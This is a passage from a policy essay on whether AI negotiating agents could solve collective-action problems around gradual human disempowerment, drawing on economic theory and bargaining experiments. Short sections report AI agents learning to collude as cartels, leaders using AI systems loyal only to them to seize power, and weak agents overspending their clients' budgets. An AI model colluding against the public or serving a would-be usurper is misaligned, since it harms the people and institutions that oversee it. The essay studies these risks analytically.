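Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove most of these costs. He works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their circumstances and negotiates with millions of other agents in the background. If your child has asthma, your agent asks for a high fee from diesel lorries that use your street. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route, then either pays or goes round. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents waive the fee.

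Agents could also form coalitions almost instantly. If a factory planned to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could jointly name a single price. One homeowner might still try to block a development by demanding a very high price, so Krier proposes that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately tells the software the least they would accept, and the club makes the developer one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Owners who habitually exaggerate would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the value they claim, and a group that vetoed a project would have to compensate those who would have benefited.

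Krier does not expect this to replace government. Somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and that decision affects more than who pays, because a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply just to get cash. Courts have to enforce the deals. Krier also accepts that rulers can break their bargains with citizens, as Acemoglu argued. No price could make it acceptable to publish an easy recipe for a deadly pathogen, so the state has to forbid such things outright. For some community decisions, Krier would have agents cast equal votes instead of bidding money.

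Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They agree that agents could compare prices, haggle, draft contracts and monitor compliance with little effort. An agent could start negotiating over a summer rental a year and a half early and continue without tiring. It could also rank thousands of jobs or homes for its client, which would make matching systems practical even if they need far more information about people's preferences than anyone will type into a form.

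But a task that takes one agent little effort can create a lot of work for others. If job seekers all use AI to write tailored applications, employers can receive so many that it becomes harder to find the right candidate. One person could also run many agents that pose as different people, so a coalition of 10,000 residents would have to prove that its members were real and distinct. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

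Copyright is an early test, because AI companies want to train their models on the work of millions of authors. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026. News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million, enough to justify large legal fees. A single novelist's permission is worth much less, but Jurcys and Fenwick think AI agents could make such small deals worthwhile. However, the two sides still disagree about whether companies need permission at all, and American courts have not settled the question. A company that expects to win in court has little reason to pay.

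### Tools for finding a deal

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three more modest tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*.

- **Facilitation:** an AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, works out where they disagree, proposes a decision and revises it after hearing their complaints.
- **Negotiation:** each party has an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator hears confidential information from all of them and looks for a deal.
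- **Arbitration:** an AI adjudicator gathers evidence about a dispute and releases money held in escrow. Either side can pay to have people reconsider the case.

Forethought thinks facilitation is already fairly feasible. Important negotiations would need delegates that serve their clients' real interests instead of flattering them, and better security than anyone can provide today. AI adjudicators can't yet handle conflicting evidence about what happened in the physical world, which would be a serious weakness in a dispute over whether a manager had really made a decision.

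In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented an early facilitation tool called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement that they might all accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments, and they preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their opinions also tended to converge. But endorsing a statement did not require anyone to give anything up.

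### People bargaining with AI

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with some money at stake. Players knew what each colour was worth to themselves but not to the others. On each of nine turns, one player offered a swap and the other two decided whether to accept. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without letting the player change it. All three used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose on each turn whether to use the help.

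In an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups without AI achieved 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62%, while the adviser and the coach made little difference. The delegate's effect could be due to chance. If the delegate had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

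Players nevertheless liked the adviser best. When Zhu and colleagues asked what they would use next time, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate. The adviser's suggestions were good, but players often ignored them or changed them into more cautious swaps. They may also have been short of time, since the model used about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn. The help seemed to work only when people gave up control of the decision, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI negotiators will slow the drift toward disempowerment.

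People who send an AI to negotiate may also get worse terms. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, a group could divide 12 points, and any two members could make a deal that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", though people made all the decisions.

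In groups with both human and AI labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. Others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals they did join. Telling some players that the AI was acting for a person made almost no difference. The penalty could fade once most people use AI representatives. In this experiment it was larger when most of the group appeared to be human, which is the situation the first users would face.

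### When each side knows only its own interests

Suppose negotiation costs nothing, but the clinic and its patients don't know what a deal is worth to each other. The clinic has the right to automate and would save between £0 and £100,000 a year by doing so. The patients, who share a single agent, would lose between £0 and £100,000. Every amount in each range is equally likely. The clinic has a reason to exaggerate its saving so that the patients will pay it more not to automate, and the patients have a reason to understate their loss. Each side will sometimes hold out for better terms and lose a deal that would have benefited both.

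Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can prevent this entirely if both sides are free to walk away, neither can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile, and no outsider subsidises them. Economists added full information to the conditions of the Coase theorem after this result, as Ellingsen and Paltseva note in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011).

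In the clinic example, half the time keeping the receptionists is worth more to the patients than it costs the clinic. Under the best possible procedure, the two sides make a deal only when the patients' loss would exceed the clinic's saving by at least £25,000, which happens 28% of the time. They still capture 84% of the potential gain, because the deals they miss have the least to gain.

Faster agents would not improve these figures, because the theorem covers every procedure, including one run by a perfectly neutral AI mediator. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. A confidential AI auditor could help by checking the clinic's saving against its accounts, but how much the patients would miss talking to a person would be much harder to check.

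The problem gets worse as more people have to agree. Suppose keeping the receptionists costs £40 a year per patient, and patients value them at anything from £0 to £100. With 10,000 patients, the total value is almost certain to be close to £500,000, well above the £400,000 cost. But what each patient claims has almost no effect on whether the receptionists stay, so each does best to claim not to care and let the others pay. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, in cases like this, the chance that any voluntary scheme will raise the money falls toward zero as the group grows, even though everybody can be confident that the deal is worth making.

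A health service could solve the problem by charging every patient £40. The 40% who value the receptionists at less than £40 would be worse off, but nobody could avoid the charge by pretending not to care. Agents that always reported their clients' wishes truthfully would also help, but only if everyone had to use one. Otherwise, each patient would do better with an agent that understated how much they valued the receptionists.

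Krier's bargaining club has a similar weakness. Krier argues that owners would gain nothing by exaggerating, because they would all receive the same payment. But if every owner has to agree, the payment must be at least as high as the highest minimum anyone names, so the owner who names it can raise the payment by exaggerating. The club could prevent this by fixing the payment in advance. But if each of 100 owners had an independent 99% chance of finding it acceptable, the chance that they all would is only 37%. Letting a majority overrule the rest would save more deals, but the minority would no longer be selling voluntarily. The tax on claimed values would discourage exaggeration, but it would also penalise people who honestly claim a high value because they are very attached to their homes.

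### The gain from staying outside

Coase's argument also assumes that everyone affected takes part in the negotiation. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that people can stay away. In their model, each party first decides separately whether to take part. Those who do then bargain, and can enforce whatever they agree at no cost.

Suppose there are ten firms. Restraint costs a firm 2.5, and each firm that restrains gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1.

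| Firms that restrain | Each of them gets | Each firm outside gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

If only two firms restrained, they would lose by it, so an agreement needs at least three members. Once it has three, a fourth firm would get 1.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it stays out. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then stop restraining and everyone would get nothing. The agreement therefore stops at three members, with a total gain of 22.5 out of a possible 75.

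Even this may be optimistic, because every firm would rather be among the seven that stay out than the three that join. If the firms decide separately, one possible outcome is that each joins with a probability of about 11%, which makes joining and staying out equally good on average. Three or more firms would then join only 8% of the time. Outcomes in Dixit and Olson's own model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small bargaining costs can rule out the efficient one. AI could make negotiation very cheap, but probably not free.

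A rule that nobody restrains unless all ten firms sign would help only if each firm believed the others would stick to it. In the layoff example, a firm that refused would then get nothing instead of 7.5. But the other nine would still gain 6.5 each by going ahead without it, and if it expects them to, it will refuse and get 9.

The rule works only if the nine cannot go ahead alone. Conditional commitments would stop them, but only if the nine could not agree to cancel those commitments and write a new agreement. If the tenth firm still refused, the nine would together give up 58.5 points by keeping their commitments. The outsider in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model would be just as tempted to test whether the others would keep theirs.

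The first three members could instead pay the others to join. Each extra firm that restrains gives the three members a total benefit of 3, and a payment of just over 1.5 would make joining worthwhile for that firm. If the three paid this to each of the other seven, all ten would restrain. But the three would then get just under 4 each, while the other seven would get just over 9 each, which gives every firm another reason to wait for others to start.

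*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on binding agreements that grow by merging, offers some hope. If ten parties share the gains in a way that accounts for later mergers, and merging benefits them in the long run, they will all join a single agreement within nine moves. Software agents could make those moves quickly. However, according to the paper, such an agreement can be efficient for its members and still be a cartel to everyone else.

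*Confining the Coase Theorem*, by Paltseva and Ellingsen, finds that two parties who can contract freely reach an efficient outcome, but that larger groups may provide too little of a shared benefit because some members stay out of the negotiation. They suggest that it can help if people do not individually own all their actions. For example, if firms needed a jointly owned licence to automate certain work, a firm could not stay out of the negotiation and automate anyway.

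### Tests with more parties

Experiments have only begun to test whether AI agents help with problems like this. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which delegating to agents increased cooperation in collective-risk games, like the one in which Milinski's students had to raise €120 together. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports a similar effect in public-goods experiments, where players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits the whole group. It also cites a survey of more than 160 studies, which found that people behave more selfishly toward computer players and may learn to exploit them.

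Other researchers have AI agents play games with one another. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three language-model agents decide in each of ten rounds whether to contribute to a common pool. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses games with ten players. In one, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. If all choose 10, each gets 10. If one chooses 0 instead, the other nine each lose 10. People's effort in such games usually falls to about 3 or 4 within ten rounds. These games test whether agents will contribute, not whether they can negotiate a binding agreement.

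*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) comes closer to negotiation. In its simulations, an AI mediator proposed compromises to agents with different views, and the number of rounds they needed to settle rose in proportion to the number of agents. Larger groups were more likely to settle within 10,000 rounds, but some groups never settled when agents were not altruistic and had to act with their coalition.

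The experiments on people and AI agents described here mostly involve three to ten players and stakes of a few dollars at most. An agreement to slow gradual disempowerment would need thousands of firms, some of which could gain millions by staying out. More capable agents would probably find good deals faster, but they would also be better at telling a firm when it would gain more by leaving the restraint to others.

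### Harms that nobody can sell

The patients could bargain with the clinic because one side or the other had a clear right. Coase wrote, as FindLaw explains, that rights must first be allocated before there can be a market in them. But nobody holds a right to much of what people would lose through gradual disempowerment. For example, no citizen owns a share of the government's dependence on its people, so nobody can refuse to give it up or ask for payment.

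If ministries and firms have the right to automate, citizens would have to pay them not to. Schlicht (2017) argues in *The Coase Mechanism and the Iteration Argument* that bargaining stops working properly when several people are entitled to do the same harmful thing and each needs a separate payment. For example, if patients paid one clinic to keep its receptionists, another might soon tell them it was considering replacing its own, and they would have to pay that clinic too.

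A legislature could create the missing right. Suppose it gives a million citizens the right to have a human official decide their case, and allows them to sell it. A ministry that wants to automate its casework offers each of them £20. Each sale reduces the citizens' influence over the government, a loss worth a hundredth of a penny to each citizen. A citizen who sells gains £20 and loses almost nothing from their own sale, so an aligned adviser would recommend selling. But if all million sell, each loses £100 worth of influence and ends up £80 worse off.

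Wealth would also distort the price. Somebody who had lost their wages to AI would have less money to spend on protecting human decision-making, and might badly need the £20. Future citizens would inherit the weaker position without anyone having bargained for them.

The legislature could forbid people from selling the right, as democracies forbid them from selling their votes. It could also require a majority to approve any sale, which is close to what Krier proposes for some community decisions. Either rule could protect citizens' influence without a deal among a million agents. But citizens would have to win either rule through politics, while they still had enough influence to do so.

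## Who gets the tools, and whether they arrive in time

Citizens could use AI representatives to push for such rules, but ministries and companies could use them to oppose the rules. Kulveit (2025) therefore argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving every person a loyal AI would help but not solve the problem.

### Representatives for companies and states

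Kulveit asks readers to imagine that people hold 60% of the world's agency, or capacity to pursue goals, while companies and states hold 20% each. People's share would grow if they alone had AI representatives, but companies and states will presumably have them too, and can spend far more on computation. If AI makes people twice as effective and companies and states six times as effective, people can do more than ever, but their share of the total falls from 60% to 33%.

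Big companies already have better lawyers than most of the people who sue them. Kulveit expects AI to widen the gap because it could remove two limits that companies face while they rely on human employees to think. When one person has to work out a problem, a company can do no better than its cleverest employee, so an outsider can sometimes outwit it. Companies also lose information between departments. With AI, a company could run a more capable model than its opponents can afford and make thousands of copies work as one.

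Individuals' AIs would serve people who want different things, so the AIs could face the same collective action problem as their owners. Kulveit concludes that people also need institutions to protect their influence, particularly a state aligned with its citizens. People would have to secure such a state before they lost much of their influence to the drift.

One reader of Kulveit's post suggested that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these AIs could debate under fixed rules, like a parliament the size of the population. The reader accepted that the government would also have to ban more powerful private representatives. In a related discussion, a sceptic doubted that a state-run system would stay loyal to citizens, because the government could reasonably require every representative to put the law first, and could then rewrite the law.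 Someone else replied that powerful groups rarely agree, so some of them would defend the system against the others.

Another reply to Kulveit is that AI representatives could coordinate far better than human negotiators when their clients share values. This is most convincing for people who want nearly the same thing, such as one landlord's tenants. But each tenant would still gain by letting the others pay, as would the members of Krier's instant coalitions. A company's advantage may also be smaller than its number of AIs suggests. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Inequality* that very similar agents increasingly duplicate one another's work, so each extra copy may add less.

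Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how unequal AIs would bargain. Kulveit's research group tried to study the question but abandoned most of the work for lack of funding.

### Experiments with unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, from electronic devices to houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The researchers gave the seller the wholesale cost, but gave the buyer only the retail price and its own budget.

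The table shows what happened when DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, faced weaker models. It covers the 39 cases in which every pair reached a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Average price, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
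| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

A buyer who relied on GPT-3.5 got half the discount of one who relied on DeepSeek-R1. This raised the average price by 2%, which came to about $30,000 because the products included property.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points against a GPT-3.5 buyer. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) found something similar in a game where one agent asks for money and another holds $100 and tries to keep it. With the agents most likely to exaggerate the gap excluded, the choice of holder accounted for 22% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of asker for 4%.

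If this pattern is general, a personal AI will be better at protecting what its client already has than at winning concessions from an institution. For example, it might do well for a tenant whose landlord wants them to give up a secure lease, but badly for a tenant without a lease who is asking for one.

The weakest models also made outright mistakes. The smaller of the two Qwen models in the main experiment agreed to exceed its client's budget in 12% of cases. Some buyers revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the retail price. These models are now old, and today's cheap models probably make fewer such errors. But companies' models have improved too, and the outcome of a negotiation depends on how the two sides' models compare.

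### Whether the losers noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal AI agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents did all the bargaining in four parallel markets, only one of which would count. In two markets, everyone's agent ran on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

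In the mixed markets, people with Opus each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. One buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it, and $38 when Haiku was. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people with Haiku could not make up for the weaker model with tougher instructions.

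The participants with Haiku did not seem to know that they were losing. Participants rated the fairness of deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance, but the survey could also have missed a real preference. Participants could at least compare their results from all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer would never see the deal that a better agent would have made.

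The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and no company was trying to exploit them. In a harsher market the losses might be larger and easier to notice. But if they stayed hidden, they would be even harder to organise against than Egypt's shrinking loaves, which people could at least see.

### Making access more equal

Krier is less worried about unequal access. In his essay on bargaining, he points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. The comparison works for tasks like selling a second-hand bike, where a better agent adds little once a cheap one can get a fair price. But in a lawsuit or a negotiation over a new factory, the side that spends more on computation could keep gaining. Sharp and colleagues likewise expect most people to have basic agents while inequality persists in the most valuable uses.

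Under "universal basic agency", every citizen would be entitled to an AI agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones. The government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. A single public provider could leave people dependent on one system and weaken competition. If that system worked badly, people with the fewest alternatives would suffer most.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another proposal, in which agents would carry credentials and deal only with others of similar ability. This could work in a large marketplace, but it would do little for an employee whose only employer used the best agent available.

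Two sides using the same model might still not be equally well represented. *PieArena* (2026) tested language models in negotiations with copies of themselves and measured how much joint value they created. Several did significantly worse than people, but none did once the researchers added software that organised how the model worked. These results do not show who would capture the gains, but a company could pay engineers to build such software for its own negotiations, while most people would use whatever came with their public agent.

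### Cartels, coups and exclusive deals

The tools could also help some people coordinate against everyone else. Vitalik Buterin (2020), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argues that barriers to coordination help protect society. When power is spread among many people, conspirators have to overcome one another's moral objections, agree on terms and worry that somebody will defect. AI negotiators could make it easier to agree on terms, and binding contracts could make defection less likely.

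A group doesn't need to break the law to do this. Suppose three parties divide 12 points a year and any two can decide the split. If A and B take 6 each, C can offer B 7 to switch sides, and A can then make C a better offer, so nobody stays excluded for long. But if A and B can bind themselves to deal only with each other, C may get nothing forever.

Coups are a more extreme case. Someone who wants to seize power usually needs many supporters, any of whom may refuse or expose the plot. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of revealing it, it has a 36% chance of staying secret. With three people, the chance is 86%. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would no longer need human supporters.

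Laws against cartels use audits, penalties and leniency for members who confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) considers how to adapt these to AI agents that learn to collude. It may be hard to tell which agent was responsible, and an owner can easily copy or modify an agent that a regulator has punished. Harmful collusion is also hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. An agreement among AI companies to slow down, for example, would limit output much as a cartel does.

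### What "defence-favoured" means

Forethought wants coordination tools to be "defence-favoured", meaning that their developers would choose and design them with these dangers in mind. One such tool is AI that checks an institution's internal records against its public claims and reports discrepancies without exposing all the data. Forethought's example of inadequate oversight is Britain's Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A second tool is software that looks for loopholes in constitutions and company charters. It would help defenders only if it were widely available, because a would-be dictator could use it to find the same loopholes.

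Forethought gives two main reasons to build such tools despite the risk. It expects somebody to build them anyway, probably with less care, and it thinks they could help the rest of society organise against people who misuse them. But it has not worked out which designs are safest. Keeping people's information completely private lets criminals collude unseen, while sharing it too widely lets companies and governments use it for surveillance.

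Tools that make conversation easier should help large groups most, since a small group, such as four executives, can already meet over dinner. But the executives may still be unable to trust one another, a problem that binding contracts and confidential checks would solve. Unfortunately, an agreement to limit AI would need those same tools most. A regulator could require companies to publish the terms of any such agreement while keeping the evidence of compliance confidential. Customers could then see whether the companies had agreed to test their models for longer or to charge more for them.

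### What people can still withhold

People need something to bargain with, however well they negotiate. If their labour, taxes and votes lose value as AI gradually disempowers them, they may no longer be able to get a deal that they could have made earlier.

Estlund (2023), in *Losing Leverage*, writes of workers' "labor market power" instead of their bargaining power because workers can use it without bargaining, by looking for a better job. A loyal AI could find that job faster, but only while employers still wanted to hire people. According to The Regulatory Review, Estlund thinks automation has already weakened American workers' ability to negotiate, and wants regulators to involve workers in writing rules for each industry.

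Workers who can still strike could use that power to win a lasting right, such as a veto over further automation. Votes may hold their value longer than labour does, because an election result is legally binding whether or not the economy needs the voters. But votes also lose value if officials can safely ignore the result, or if AI increasingly shapes what people vote for.

IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* therefore argues for rebuilding worker power now. It proposes benefits that workers could carry between jobs and spend on union membership, legal help or training. Brookings' *Workers must use their newfound leverage to protect their careers from automation* gave similar advice during the labour shortage of the early 2020s and expected workers' advantage to be brief. But the Yale Budget Lab has not found a clear effect of AI on employment, which suggests that workers may have more time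 than these warnings imply.

### The case for waiting

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues for responding to the problem as it emerges, partly in the hope that truthful AI and better coordination tools will help a great deal if researchers solve alignment. Acting too early also has drawbacks, because people know little about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. But by the time they know more, it may be too entrenched. Sharp and colleagues describe this as the Collingridge dilemma.

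Whether people gain by waiting to bargain depends on how quickly the tools improve and how quickly people lose leverage. Suppose some workers could get a permanent deal worth 60 today if they negotiated perfectly. With today's tools they would get 50% of that. Better tools raise this share by 5 percentage points a year, up to 90%, but the value of a perfect deal falls as AI replaces the workers. The table shows what they would get.

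| Their leverage falls each year by | They sign now | They wait 4 years | They wait 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| 10% | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| 20% | 30 | 17 | 9 |

They do best to wait for better tools at 5%, but should accept the clumsier deal now at 10% or more. Nobody knows which row is realistic, and the two rates are probably linked, because advances that produce better AI negotiators will also produce better AI workers.

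Davidson's argument is stronger for presidents and chief executives than for these workers. If an agreement needs the signatures of a few leaders, those signatures will still matter in ten years, and better tools may make the agreement easier to reach. A call-centre worker may have nothing to offer by then. One compromise is to secure a right to renegotiate instead of settling everything early. For example, a union with a veto over new uses of AI could decide how to use that veto as the effects became clearer.

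### Who will use the tools first

People also have to adopt these tools together, which can itself be a collective action problem. The problem is mild when a tool pays for itself. An AI negotiator that costs a firm £10,000 a year and saves it £50,000 is worth buying even if nobody else has one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) explains that automated bargaining could extend to suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a human negotiator. Private buyers will adopt such tools without any campaign to promote them.

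If a monitoring system for a whole industry costs £1 million and brings benefits of £5 million spread equally over 1,000 firms, each firm gains £5,000, and none will pay for it alone. Forethought therefore expects confidential monitoring to need public or charitable money. It also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses do, although the stakes in diplomacy may be higher.

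A service for making conditional commitments falls between these cases. A firm gives up little by joining, so common knowledge that the others were ready to join could be enough to persuade it. AI representatives that always tell the truth may face more resistance. One reader of Forethought's essay worried that people who used them would lose out to people who bargained for themselves and lied. One of its authors replied that an honest AI could still withhold information, and might gain from a reputation for honesty that few individuals have enough dealings to earn.

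If commercial demand decides which tools are built first, companies will probably have excellent AI negotiators before the public has reliable ways to monitor them. Unions and tenants' associations could narrow the gap by buying AI representation for all their members. Members would then have better agents than most could afford alone, and would already be organised to use them together. IPPR's portable benefits could help to pay for this. A union would find it easiest while its members still had jobs, because their wages could fund it and employers would still take its threat to strike seriously.
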